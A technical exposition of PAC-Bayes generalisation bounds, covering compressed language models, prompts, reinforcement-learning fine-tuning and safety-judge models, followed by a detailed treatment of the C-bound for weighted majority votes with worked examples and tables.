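The data-free bounds can be used to test explanations of why networks generalise. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network compresses better than a fully connected one with the same number of weights (500,000). When the pixels are shuffled, the fully connected network compresses better, and when the labels are shuffled, every bound rises to 100%. Randomness in training seems to matter much less. On MNIST, the best bound was 11.55% with stochastic gradient descent and 11.20% with gradient descent on the full dataset. For a standard residual network on CIFAR-10, the bounds were 74.68% with stochastic gradient descent and 75.3% with the full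 dataset. Noisy gradients are therefore not needed for guarantees of this quality, but the bounds are too loose to show whether the noise improves the test error by a few points.

### Whole language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. This causes two problems for the theorem. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, and the usual loss, −log₂ of the probability given to the correct token, has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solve the first by treating each document as one example. For the second, they mix the model's prediction with a uniform guess over the V tokens in its vocabulary:

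p(token) = (1 − α)·p_model(token) + α/V.

The loss then stays within a range of Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α) bits. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, Δ is 18.8. The square-root bound still holds if we multiply its complexity term by Δ.

To get a small enough file, they combined the random subspace with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which represents the change in a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch in this form on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with more than 9 billion tokens. For the version with 124 million weights, the bound on the loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The bound on the error rate of the model's top prediction was 96.41%.

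The certified model is a very poor language model. Its validation loss was 10.53 bits per token, against 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2. This means it gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,500 on (geometric) average, instead of 1 in 20, and it reportedly often wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary model's bound was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues also trained models on text with the tokens of each sequence in random order. The bound on top-prediction error became vacuous, but the bound on the loss did not, so a model can have a non-vacuous loss bound without learning anything about word order.

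They conclude that larger language models have better bounds and are more compressible. The evidence is weak. For models with 124 million to 849 million weights, the bound on the loss varied only between 12.12 and 11.95 bits, and it was 12.10 for the model with 773 million weights. The error bounds had no clear trend either.

OpenWebText has about eight million documents, so counting tokens instead of documents would make m more than a thousand times larger. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), a follow-up by largely the same group, does this with a martingale argument. Given the text so far, the difference between the loss on the next token and its expected value has mean zero, even though the tokens depend on one another. Sums of such differences stay small much as sums of independent errors do.

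With so many more examples, milder compression is enough to give non-vacuous bounds, even for LLaMA2-70B, a model used in practice. For illustration, 70 billion weights at two bits each take 140 billion bits, or 0.14 bits per token for a trillion tokens. But the guarantee is narrower. It bounds the expected loss on a fresh next token, averaged over the contexts in the training data, and does not cover new documents.

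### Prompts

Most users of a language model start from one that someone else trained. If that model is fixed before the certification data arrive, it can be part of the file format, and the file then only has to describe the changes made to the model.

A prompt is the smallest change of this kind. It is already a string of text, and another language model can supply the prior by giving each possible prompt a probability. The divergence is then −ln P(prompt). In 2023, Akinwande and colleagues optimised prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and obtained ImageNet bounds within a few percentage points of the test error. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), who credit them with the idea, wanted bounds for much smaller samples. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, they optimised prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech in online comments, using at most 160 labelled examples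 per prompt.

A prompt's probability depended heavily on the prior's instructions. The handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" had a negative log-probability of 39.6 nats under a prior with no instructions, but 26.9 nats when the instructions identified the task as hate speech detection. With the same instructions, a search for the lowest bound found "Is this hate speech?", which had a negative log-probability of only 17.4 nats, a training error of 0.131 and a test error of 0.112. A longer prompt optimised for accuracy alone had a negative log-probability of 83.3 nats and a lower training error of 0.087, but a higher test error of 0.141.

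For the short prompt, Madras and colleagues report a bound of 0.468 at 90% confidence. They seem to have dropped a factor of two in the last term of their formula, which would otherwise give 0.61, worse than a coin toss. Inverting kl exactly gives 0.37, which is a useful bound. However, the search algorithm tested promising prompts on more examples, and the theorem assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so it is unclear whether the bound strictly holds.

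### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, whereas a prompt can only draw on what the model already does well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a question, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify models trained this way for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

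The teacher was Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights, fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA. A student then learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on text the student had generated. The student could change only 16 numbers in each of 249 weight matrices, 3,984 in total. With these rounded to five levels, its update took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits to encode. The bound does not depend on how the update was found, so using a teacher that is far too large to certify does not loosen it.

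The model's answers are random, so Zhu and colleagues draw the random numbers separately. Each answer then becomes a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the update. With m questions in the dataset, of which they sampled m₀ = 4,096 and generated n = 64 answers to each, the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√n)·√( [ L ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(3/δ) ] / 2m ) + √( ln(3/δ) / 2m₀ ).

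The deduction is 11 percentage points for mathematics, with 7,726 bits and 456,285 questions, and 6 points for database queries, with 7,987 bits and 2.5 million questions. Across the four subjects, the certified accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, so overfitting cannot explain the improvement. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

A held-out test would have given a stronger guarantee here too. Each training stage ran for 200 steps of 64 questions, so it used at most 12,800, and most of the mathematics questions were never used in training. The paper includes a theorem for models evaluated on separate data, which has no penalty for compression. With 4,096 unused questions and 64 answers to each, it would subtract about 2.4 points from the measured accuracy, and it would also apply to the more accurate teacher.

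### Judges of other models' output

Labelled data are scarcer when people have to check whether a chatbot's reply is safe. Companies increasingly give this job to a second language model, called a judge or guardrail model. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapted five such models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to four sets of labelled conversations. Their bounds limit the judge's error rate on prompts and replies from the same source as the labelled sample. Changing the chatbot, its settings or the mix of prompts requires a new bound.

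Their most compact method, LoRA-GT, can adapt a model by learning a single number per layer. For a 32-layer judge at two bits per number, this takes 64 bits, plus 16 bits for a scale that all layers share. Separate scales would have raised the total from 80 bits to 576. Encoding the length adds 11 bits, so the divergence is about 63 nats, which is small enough that even 792 examples can give a non-vacuous bound. Standard LoRA updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and their bounds were vacuous on every dataset.

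The table gives the range over the five judges, using the LoRA-GT version with the lowest bound for each.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Test error, standard LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Bound, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.087–0.112 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.360–0.395 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.080–0.116 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.258–0.305 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.106–0.118 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.178–0.322 |
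| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.140–0.146 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.169–0.226 |

On BeaverTails, the bounds are very tight, within two percentage points of the test error. The loss of accuracy is modest there, but on Egida the average test error rises from about 10% to 17%. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss as generally slight, but Egida is the dataset where labels are scarcest and a bound that needs no separate test data should help most.

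They also compared their certificates with bounds from held-out data. The held-out bound was tighter when about 10% of the examples were reserved on the two smallest datasets, and about 1% on Aegis. For Egida, 10% is 79 examples. A standard LoRA judge that made 8 errors on them would have a binomial bound of about 0.18, half the value of the certificates in the table.

### What pretraining hides

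An 80-bit update cannot contain much knowledge about unsafe conversations, so nearly all of the judge's ability comes from the model it started with. The bound takes that model as given and doesn't explain its ability, and bounds for prompts and for reinforcement learning have the same limitation. A bound with a learned prior also takes its prior as given, but here the prior was trained on someone else's data.

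That makes it hard to check that the prior is independent of the examples used for the bound, which here means that the pretrained model was not trained on them. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of their benchmarks being in the judges' training data, but outsiders usually cannot verify this, and many of the datasets in these papers were public before the models existed. If the labels were in a model's training data, a short prompt or a tiny update may be enough to make it reproduce them, and the bound would be too low. Computing the bound on new, private examples avoids this problem.

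### Certifying the network in use

For a model trained from scratch, the obstacle is that a bound for the compressed network does not limit the error of the original network, which is usually the one people want to use.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, try to avoid this by dropping the prior, the posterior and the divergence. They divide the space of examples into K cells and count the number mᵢ of the m training examples in each. Their bound adds two terms to the training error, one that depends mainly on Σ(mᵢ/m)² and one that depends mainly on Σ√mᵢ/m. Both terms can be small if there are few enough cells that each is well filled, but enough that none dominates. Than and Phan report non-vacuous bounds for all 30 ImageNet networks they tested, which have up to 600 million weights. A large Vision Transformer with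 a validation error of 0.2 has a bound of 0.3.

The formula cannot be right, because it does not account for how strongly the network depends on its training data. With 200 equally full cells and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the terms it adds to the training error come to about 0.24 at 90% confidence. A lookup table that returns the stored label for every training image and a wrong label for every other image makes no training errors. The formula therefore bounds the table's risk at about 0.24, although the table misclassifies practically every new image.

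Than and Phan state the theorem for any model, including one that depends on the sample, but the lookup table is a counterexample. The outline of their proof suggests that the gap is in the step where they replace the trained model with a fixed one and average over models afterwards. Once we know which model training produced, the training examples no longer behave like a fresh sample.

The formula is safe if the network was trained without these examples, but then a test-set bound is much tighter. For a network with an error of 0.2 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the binomial bound is about 0.203 and requires no compression or cells. Without such a test set, one can bound the original network's error by adding the rate at which it disagrees with the compressed network to the compressed network's bound. The same approach applies to votes among neural networks.

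## The C-bound: from average error to disagreement

The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the Gibbs risk R(G), so to certify a majority vote we also need an inequality that bounds its risk R(B) in terms of averages over Q. The oldest such inequality, R(B) ≤ 2R(G), uses only the Gibbs risk. The C-bound also uses the disagreement d, the probability that two voters drawn independently from Q give different labels. Both are oracle bounds, so the calculations here treat the true values of R(G) and d as known.

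### The margin and its moments

Let the labels be −1 and +1, and let W be the total weight of the voters that are wrong on a given example. The margin of the vote on that example is the weight of the correct voters minus the weight of the wrong ones:

M = (1 − W) − W = 1 − 2W.

It is 1 when every voter is right and −1 when every voter is wrong. The vote errs when M is negative. Germain and colleagues also count a tie as an error, so that

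R(B) = Pr(M ≤ 0),

where the probability is over a new example.

The mean of W is the Gibbs risk, so E[M] = 1 − 2R(G). The mean of M² depends on the disagreement. We can write M as y times the average prediction of the voters, and y² = 1, so M² is the square of that average prediction. This square equals the average of h₁(x)·h₂(x) over two voters drawn independently from Q. The product is 1 when the two agree and −1 when they differ, which gives

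E[M²] = 1 − 2d.

Because d does not depend on the true label, unlabelled examples are enough to estimate it. The joint error e, the probability that two independently drawn voters are both wrong, is the mean of W². Since W = W² + W(1 − W), and the mean of 2W(1 − W) is d, we get R(G) = e + d/2.

### The factor-two bound

The quantity 1 − M is never negative, so Markov's inequality gives

R(B) = Pr(1 − M ≥ 1) ≤ E[1 − M] = 2R(G).

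When the majority vote errs, voters with at least half of the total weight are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the voters' weighted average error rate.

The majority vote's error is exactly twice the Gibbs classifier's only if, on every example, either all the voters are right or the voters who are wrong hold exactly half of the weight. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, point out that the factor of two is tight only in the worst case, and that in practice the vote usually makes fewer errors than the Gibbs classifier.

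Germain and colleagues describe the opposite extreme. Suppose that on every example, the wrong voters have a total weight of 1/2 − ε. The majority vote is then always correct, but R(G) is also 1/2 − ε, so the factor-two bound is 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the bound allows an error rate of 98%. A bound based on R(G) alone cannot do better, because another set of voters with nearly the same R(G) might have a majority-vote error rate close to 98%.

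### Adding the variance

In the perfect vote, the margin is 2ε on every example. Its mean is tiny, but it never varies, so it never reaches zero. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also known as Cantelli's inequality, makes use of this. For a random variable Z with a finite variance and any a > 0,

Pr(Z ≤ E[Z] − a) ≤ Var(Z) / (Var(Z) + a²).

Take Z = M and a = E[M], which is allowed if E[M] is positive, or equivalently if R(G) is below 1/2. The left-hand side becomes Pr(M ≤ 0), which is R(B). The denominator becomes Var(M) + (E[M])² = E[M²], and the result is the C-bound, in three equal forms:

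R(B) ≤ Var(M) / E[M²] = 1 − (E[M])² / E[M²] = 1 − (1 − 2R(G))² / (1 − 2d).

The middle form also has a two-line proof. Replacing the negative values of M with zero cannot lower its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new mean is at most √(E[M²]·Pr(M > 0)). Squaring and rearranging gives the bound.

The first form shows that the bound is never negative, and the middle one shows that it never exceeds 1. The last form is the most useful in practice because it contains only the two averages that PAC-Bayes theorems can bound. The C-bound falls when the voters become more accurate, and also when they disagree more at the same average accuracy. For the perfect vote above, Var(M) = 0, so the C-bound is 0.

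In 2006, Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues, in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for the Risk of the Majority Vote*, stated the bound in terms of the wrong weight W:

R(B) ≤ Var(W) / ( Var(W) + (1/2 − R(G))² ).

This is the same number, since M = 1 − 2W. The idea of combining the mean and the variance of the margin is older. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, used the ordinary two-sided Chebyshev inequality to show that

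R(B) ≤ Var(M) / (E[M])².

Breiman called the mean margin the "strength" of the forest, s, and bounded the variance by ρ(1 − s²), where ρ is the average correlation between the trees. The resulting bound, R(B) ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s², shows that accurate trees with weakly correlated errors make a good forest. Breiman meant it as a guide to building forests and expected it to be numerically loose.

If Breiman's inequality gives the value b, the C-bound for the same vote is b/(1 + b). The two are nearly equal when b is small. As R(G) approaches 1/2, b grows without limit, but b/(1 + b) stays below 1. According to *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026), only the PAC-Bayes literature uses the name "C-bound".

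### How much disagreement is enough

Suppose R(G) is 0.30, so the mean margin is 0.4 and its square is 0.16. The table shows how the bounds change with the disagreement d. If all voters have the same risk, we can convert d into Breiman's average correlation ρ using d = 2R(G)(1 − R(G))(1 − ρ).

| Disagreement d | Average correlation ρ | Factor-two bound | Breiman's inequality | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
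| 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 2.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.42 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The C-bound equals the factor-two bound when d = 0.30, which is also the value of R(G). This is a general rule. The C-bound is at most 2R(G) when

(1 − 2R(G))² / (1 − 2d) ≥ 1 − 2R(G),

and dividing by 1 − 2R(G), which is positive, leaves d ≥ R(G). So the C-bound is the smaller of the two exactly when the voters disagree more often than they err on average. Since e = R(G) − d/2, the condition d > R(G) is the same as e/R(G) < 1/2. That ratio is the probability that a second voter is wrong on an example that the first voter got wrong. The C-bound therefore beats the factor of two when a second opinion corrects a mistake more often than it repeats it. A simpler bound of 4e, from the joint error alone, is never smaller than the C-bound.

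The table stops at 0.42 because no larger disagreement is possible. The variance of M cannot be negative, so 1 − 2d is at least (1 − 2R(G))², which rearranges to

d ≤ 2R(G)(1 − R(G)).

The C-bound is useful only when d is between R(G) and this ceiling. Over that range the bound falls from 2R(G) to 0, most steeply near the ceiling. Raising d from 0.40 to 0.42 lowers the bound by 0.20, compared with 0.13 for raising d from 0.20 to 0.30.

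For weak voters, the C-bound falls to zero over a very narrow range of disagreement d. With R(G) = 0.45, it is 0.90 at d = 0.45, 0.50 at d = 0.49 and 0 at d = 0.495. The last half percentage point of disagreement takes the bound from chance level to a guarantee of zero error. This sensitivity is harmless when we know d exactly, but it makes certified versions of the bound fragile.

### The best bound from two averages

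Lacasse and colleagues note that Cantelli's inequality is the tightest possible if we know only a random variable's mean and variance. A margin must also lie between −1 and 1, and using this fact can give a tighter bound. Germain and colleagues prove that some margin distribution with the given moments attains the C-bound exactly when d ≥ R(G), which is also the condition for the C-bound to beat the factor-of-two bound.

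Their proof constructs the worst case. For R(G) = 0.30 and d = 0.40, the voters tie on 20% of the examples, and on the other 80%, voters with exactly three quarters of the weight are correct. The margin is then 0 or 0.5, with a mean of 0.4 and a mean square of 0.2, which match the given R(G) and d. Ties count as errors, so the vote has a risk of 0.20, which equals the C-bound.

But a perfect vote can have the same R(G) and d. If the margin is 0.2 on half of the examples and 0.6 on the other half, its mean is again 0.4 and its mean square 0.2, and the vote is never wrong. So we can conclude from the two averages only that the risk is between 0 and 0.20.

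When d is below R(G), neither the C-bound nor the factor of two is the best possible. If the vote errs, W is at least 1/2, and then W + 2W(1 − W) ≥ 1, because the difference between the two sides is (2W − 1)(1 − W). Averaging over examples gives

R(B) ≤ R(G) + d.

The bound R(G) + d on the majority vote's error holds for any d. When d < R(G), it is smaller than 2R(G) and is the best possible bound. The majority vote reaches it if all the voters are wrong on a fraction R(G) − d of the examples, split evenly on a fraction 2d, and right on the rest. For R(G) = 0.30 and d = 0.20, the bound is 0.50, compared with 0.60 from the factor of two and 0.73 from the C-bound.

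The earlier example of three equally weighted voters and six inputs illustrates both cases. R(G) is 1/3 in every row.

| Inputs that voters 1, 2 and 3 get wrong | d | 2R(G) | C-bound | R(G) + d | Majority-vote risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| {1,2}, {1,2}, {1,2} | 0 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| {1,2}, {2,3}, {1,3} | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

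In the top row, exactly one voter is wrong on each input, so the margin is constant and the C-bound is exact. The voters in the bottom row disagree more than the identical voters in the middle row, yet their vote is worse, so more disagreement at the same average error does not always improve a vote. For a given R(G), the vote's largest possible risk rises with d until d reaches R(G), and then falls.

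### A hundred independent voters

Suppose 100 voters have equal weights, each has a risk of 0.30, and their errors are independent. The correctness of a single voter, scored as +1 or −1, has a variance of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. The margin is the average of 100 such scores, so its variance is 0.0084, and the C-bound is

0.0084 / (0.0084 + 0.16) ≈ 0.050.

This is far tighter than the factor-two bound of 0.60. Germain and colleagues give a simpler formula for n independent voters, 1/(n(1 − 2R(G))²), which here gives 0.0625. The bound tends to zero as n grows, even for weak voters, provided R(G) stays a fixed distance below 1/2.

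The exact risk is much lower, at about 0.00002, which is the binomial probability that at least 50 of the 100 voters are wrong. The C-bound is more than 2,000 times larger. With 1,000 voters, the C-bound falls to about 0.005, while the exact risk is below 10^(−39). The gap grows because the C-bound shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of voters, while the exact risk shrinks exponentially.

Most of this gap comes from using only pairs of voters. Independence of all 100 voters is a much stronger assumption than zero correlation within each pair. Suppose that exactly 50 voters are wrong on 5% of the examples and about 29 are wrong on each remaining example, with the wrong voters picked at random for each example. Any two voters then have practically uncorrelated errors and a risk of about 0.30 each, but the vote ties on 5% of the examples. The averages R(G) and d are the same as for independent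 voters, so no bound based only on them can rule out this case. A tighter bound would need information about larger groups of voters.

Real voters learn from the same data, so their errors are usually correlated. If the correlation between any two of the 100 voters is 0.1, the variance of the margin rises to 0.092 and the C-bound to 0.36. Adding more voters hardly helps, since the C-bound would still be 0.34 with infinitely many.

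### Boosted decision stumps

Lacasse and colleagues used 11 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small data sets, to test whether R(G) and d contain enough information about real votes. Germain and colleagues later repeated the experiment. Both groups used AdaBoost, an algorithm that adds one voter at a time and gives more weight to training examples that the earlier voters got wrong. The voters were decision stumps, which are trees with a single split.

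In the later experiment, Germain and colleagues trained on half of each data set for 100 rounds. After every five rounds, they measured the vote on the other half, which gave 20 votes per data set. The vote almost always had a lower risk than the Gibbs classifier, but R(G) did not predict how low it would be. The disagreement and the variance of the margin predicted it no better. The C-bound, which combines these quantities, was almost linearly related to the risk of the vote.

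Germain and colleagues calculated these C-bound values from the labelled test examples with no allowance for sampling error, so the values are not certificates. Anyone who has those labels can count the errors of the vote and apply the binomial bound. The experiment does support choosing R(G) and d as the quantities to estimate. Because a linear relation allows a constant factor, the C-bound can rank votes well and still be well above their risks.

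A second experiment used the C-bound to decide when to stop AdaBoost, without using test labels. The C-bound holds for any distribution of examples, including the uniform distribution on the training set, where it bounds the vote's training error. Germain and colleagues ran AdaBoost for 1,000 rounds on at most 400 training examples, kept the vote with the lowest training C-bound, and measured its test error. They compared this stopping rule with four others on 17 data splits, and the votes it selected had an average test error of 0.143.

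| Alternative rule | Average test error | Splits where the C-bound rule did better / equally well / worse | Probability that the C-bound rule is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest training error | 0.151 | 10 / 4 / 3 | 91% |
| Lowest error on a 10% validation set | 0.170 | 10 / 1 / 6 | 86% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.144 | 6 / 4 / 7 | 57% |
| No early stopping | 0.150 | 12 / 3 / 2 | 90% |

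The averages and counts are calculated from the published test errors, and the probabilities come from Germain and colleagues' statistical test. Cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, five times over, did about as well as the C-bound and won on one more split. It takes more computing time because it reruns AdaBoost for each fold. The validation set was a weak baseline because it contained at most 40 examples. On the task of telling the letters D and O apart, it stopped AdaBoost after one round, with a test error of 0.143 instead of 0.041.

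Once the training error stops falling, it no longer distinguishes between rounds, and Germain and colleagues then used the earliest round with the lowest error. The C-bound keeps changing because it depends on the margins as well as the number of errors. On the Mushroom data, the training error was lowest after 38 rounds, where the test error was 0.024, and the C-bound was lowest after 612 rounds, where the test error was 0.010. Selecting by the C-bound could also mean stopping too soon. On the Glass data, it led to round 72 and a test error of 0.252, while selecting by training error led to round 299 and a test error of 0.196.

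The evidence that the C-bound is a better rule than training error is moderate. A simpler sign test gave p-values of 0.05 against training error and 0.60 against cross-validation, and three of the 17 splits came from the same collection of letters.

### More than two labels

With more than two labels, Breiman defined the margin as the weight on the correct label minus the largest weight on any other label. The vote still errs only if this margin is zero or negative, so the proof of the C-bound goes through unchanged. Laviolette, Morvant and colleagues (2015), in *On Generalizing the C-Bound to the Multiclass and Multi-label Settings*, state the result as

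R(B) ≤ 1 − (E[M])² / E[M²], if E[M] > 0.

However, the disagreement no longer determines E[M²], and the bound is much harder to minimise because it requires finding the strongest wrong label. Laviolette and colleagues also prove a version that compares the correct label with each wrong label separately, but it is a sum of ratios, which is also awkward to minimise.

Another way out is to compare the weight on the correct label with a fixed threshold. A label with more than half of the weight always wins, so the vote can err only if W is at least 1/2. Cantelli's inequality then gives the 2006 formula in W again, for any number of labels. Masegosa and colleagues write it with the joint error:

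R(B) ≤ (e − R(G)²) / (e − R(G) + 1/4), if R(G) < 1/2.

With more than two classes, two voters can both be wrong and still disagree, so R(G) = e + d/2 no longer holds. Estimating e also requires labelled data.

The condition R(G) < 1/2 is also much more restrictive when there are many labels. Suppose there are ten labels, and on every example the correct one has 40% of the weight while the rest is spread evenly over the other nine. Each wrong label then has less than 7% of the weight, so the vote is always correct. Breiman's margin is the same on every example, so the C-bound based on it is 0. But R(G) is 0.60, so the threshold version does not apply.

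*On the Generalization of the C-Bound to Structured Output Ensemble Methods* (Laviolette, Morvant and colleagues, 2015) compares these bounds on UCI data. The researchers used a multiclass form of AdaBoost to train 16 votes per data set, with 100 to 1,000 trees of depth two to five, and again calculated everything on test data. The correlation with the vote's risk was 0.75 for the factor-two bound, 0.88 for the C-bound with Breiman's margin, and only 0.57 for the version with a threshold of 1/2. Lower thresholds, chosen according to the number of labels, raised the correlation to as much as 0.91, but the resulting quantities are no longer upper bounds on the risk.

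## Estimating the C-bound from training data and minimising it

The C-bound can be far lower than the factor-two bound when we know the Gibbs risk R(G) and the disagreement d exactly, but in practice we have to estimate both from a sample. Because the C-bound rises with R(G) and falls with d, a certified version needs an upper limit on R(G) and a lower limit on d, and both must hold for whatever weights Q the learner picks. Small gaps between these limits and the true values become large gaps in the C-bound, so with a small sample the C-bound can give a worse certificate than the factor-two bound.

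### Why pairs of voters double the divergence

The PAC-Bayes theorem already limits R(G). To limit d as well, Germain and colleagues treat each pair of voters as a single object, whose loss on an example is 1 if the two voters give different labels and 0 if they agree. The disagreement is the average of this loss under Q², the distribution that draws two voters independently from Q. The theorem's proof works for any loss between 0 and 1, so it also works for pairs, with P² as the prior. The divergence becomes

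KL(Q²‖P²) = E ln( Q(h₁)Q(h₂) / (P(h₁)P(h₂)) ) = 2·KL(Q‖P),

because the logarithm of the product splits into two terms, each with average KL(Q‖P). With probability at least 1 − δ, the disagreement d_S on the training sample therefore satisfies, for all Q at once,

kl( d_S ‖ d ) ≤ [ 2·KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ(m)/δ) ] / m.

Here ξ(m) is the sum from the proof of the theorem, which is about 40.3 for m = 1000. The same inequality holds for the joint error e, with the same sample size m, because we can evaluate every pair of voters on every example.

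### Four certified bounds

Germain and colleagues number their bounds on the risk of the majority vote:

- PAC-Bound 0 is twice the upper limit on R(G).
- PAC-Bound 1 puts the upper limit on R(G) and the lower limit on d into the C-bound. Each limit may fail with probability δ/2.
- PAC-Bound 1′ does the same but estimates d from unlabelled examples, which are often plentiful.
- PAC-Bound 2 limits e and d jointly and takes the largest C-bound among the pairs (e, d) that remain possible.

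The earlier example has KL(Q‖P) = 5, m = 1000, δ = 0.05 and an empirical Gibbs risk of 0.30, and we now assume an empirical disagreement of 0.40. If the true risk and disagreement equalled these empirical values, the C-bound would be 1 − 0.4²/0.2 = 0.20 and the factor-two bound would be 0.60. PAC-Bound 0 is 2 × 0.373 = 0.746, as calculated before.

PAC-Bound 1 takes three steps. For the risk, the right-hand side is [5 + ln(40.3/0.025)]/1000 ≈ 0.0124, and inverting kl upwards from 0.30 gives R(G) ≤ 0.375. For the disagreement, it is [10 + ln(40.3/0.025)]/1000 ≈ 0.0174, and inverting downwards from 0.40 gives d ≥ 0.312. The C-bound for these two limits is

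1 − (1 − 0.750)² / (1 − 0.624) ≈ 0.83.

So the C-bound is three times tighter than the factor-of-two bound if we know R(G) and d, but looser if we have to estimate them from 1000 examples.

Most of the loosening comes from the numerator. The limit on R(G) lowers the mean margin 1 − 2R(G) from 0.40 to 0.25, which reduces the numerator, its square, from 0.16 to 0.0625. The bound would be 0.69 if only R(G) were uncertain and d were known to be 0.40, and 0.58 if only d were uncertain. Doubling the divergence adds little, since PAC-Bound 1 would still be 0.82 without it.

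PAC-Bound 1′ can recover part of the loss. If 100,000 unlabelled examples from the same distribution give the same empirical disagreement, the lower limit on d rises to 0.390 and the bound falls to 0.72, slightly below PAC-Bound 0.

PAC-Bound 2 needs no extra data. Two voters can both be wrong, disagree, or both be right, with probabilities e, d and 1 − e − d. Germain and colleagues extend kl to three outcomes:

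kl(q₁, q₂‖p₁, p₂) = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + (1 − q₁ − q₂) ln( (1 − q₁ − q₂)/(1 − p₁ − p₂) ).

They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

kl( e_S, d_S ‖ e, d ) ≤ [ 2·KL(Q‖P) + ln((ξ(m) + m)/δ) ] / m.

The proof follows the one for two outcomes, and the unknown probabilities cancel in the same way. The remaining sum is ξ(m) + m, about 1,040 for m = 1000. The 2006 version of the theorem by Lacasse and colleagues had (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 instead, about 500,000, which adds 6 nats to the log term.

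In the example, the right-hand side is 0.0199. The pairs (e, d) that satisfy the inequality form an egg-shaped region around the observed values (0.10, 0.40). Germain and colleagues use the ceiling d ≤ 2R(G)(1 − R(G)) to remove the pairs that no distribution of examples could produce, then search the rest for the largest C-bound. The search is easy because the C-bound is a concave function of e and d. The largest value occurs at about (0.17, 0.36) and gives a bound of 0.679.

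PAC-Bound 1 is looser because it combines the worst value of R(G) with the worst value of d, a pair that the data practically rule out. R(G) = 0.375 and d = 0.312 give a joint error of 0.219. The three-outcome divergence for this pair is about 0.053, far above the permitted 0.0199.

In the next table, KL(Q‖P), δ and the empirical values stay fixed while the sample size m increases. Germain and colleagues report the values of PAC-Bounds 0 and 2 for m = 1000, and the other values follow from the formulas.

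| Labelled examples m | PAC-Bound 0 (factor two) | PAC-Bound 1 | PAC-Bound 1′, if d is known exactly | PAC-Bound 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| No sampling error | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

PAC-Bound 1 becomes tighter than the factor-two bound at just under 3,000 examples. With 100,000 examples, we get R(G) ≤ 0.308 and d ≥ 0.390, and PAC-Bound 1 is about half the factor-two bound. It is still well above the 0.20 that we would get without sampling error, whereas the factor-two bound has almost reached its limit of 0.60.

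An even simpler oracle bound does better than PAC-Bound 2 at m = 1000. For a given joint error e below 1/4, the C-bound is largest when d = 2e, where it equals 4e. Bounding e alone gives e ≤ 0.1635 in the example, so the vote's risk is at most 0.65. With the true value of e, 4e would be 0.40, twice the C-bound, but it requires estimating only e and does not divide by a small number. Germain and colleagues also tighten PAC-Bound 2 with a separate bound on e, which lowers it from 0.679 to 0.660.

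### Votes with small margins

Sampling error affects the C-bound most when the mean margin is close to zero. Suppose we add a voter and its exact opposite to the vote from the example, each with 45% of the total weight. The two cancel, so every decision stays the same, but every margin shrinks to a tenth of its size. The mean margin falls from 0.4 to 0.04 and the mean squared margin from 0.2 to 0.002. The C-bound stays at 0.20 because the squared mean margin and the mean squared margin both shrink by a factor of 100. But allowing for an error of 0.01 in R(G) raises the C-bound to 0.28 for the original vote and to 0.80 for the diluted one.

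Germain and colleagues ran AdaBoost with decision stumps on half of the 8,124 examples in the Mushroom data and computed every bound after each of 60 rounds. PAC-Bound 1 was generally tighter than PAC-Bound 0, and PAC-Bound 2 was substantially tighter than both. PAC-Bound 1′, for which they estimated d from the other half of the data without its labels, was the tightest. After eight rounds all the bounds began to deteriorate, although the empirical C-bound was still falling. AdaBoost tends to build votes whose mean margin is only slightly above zero, where both the numerator and the denominator of the C-bound's fraction are tiny.

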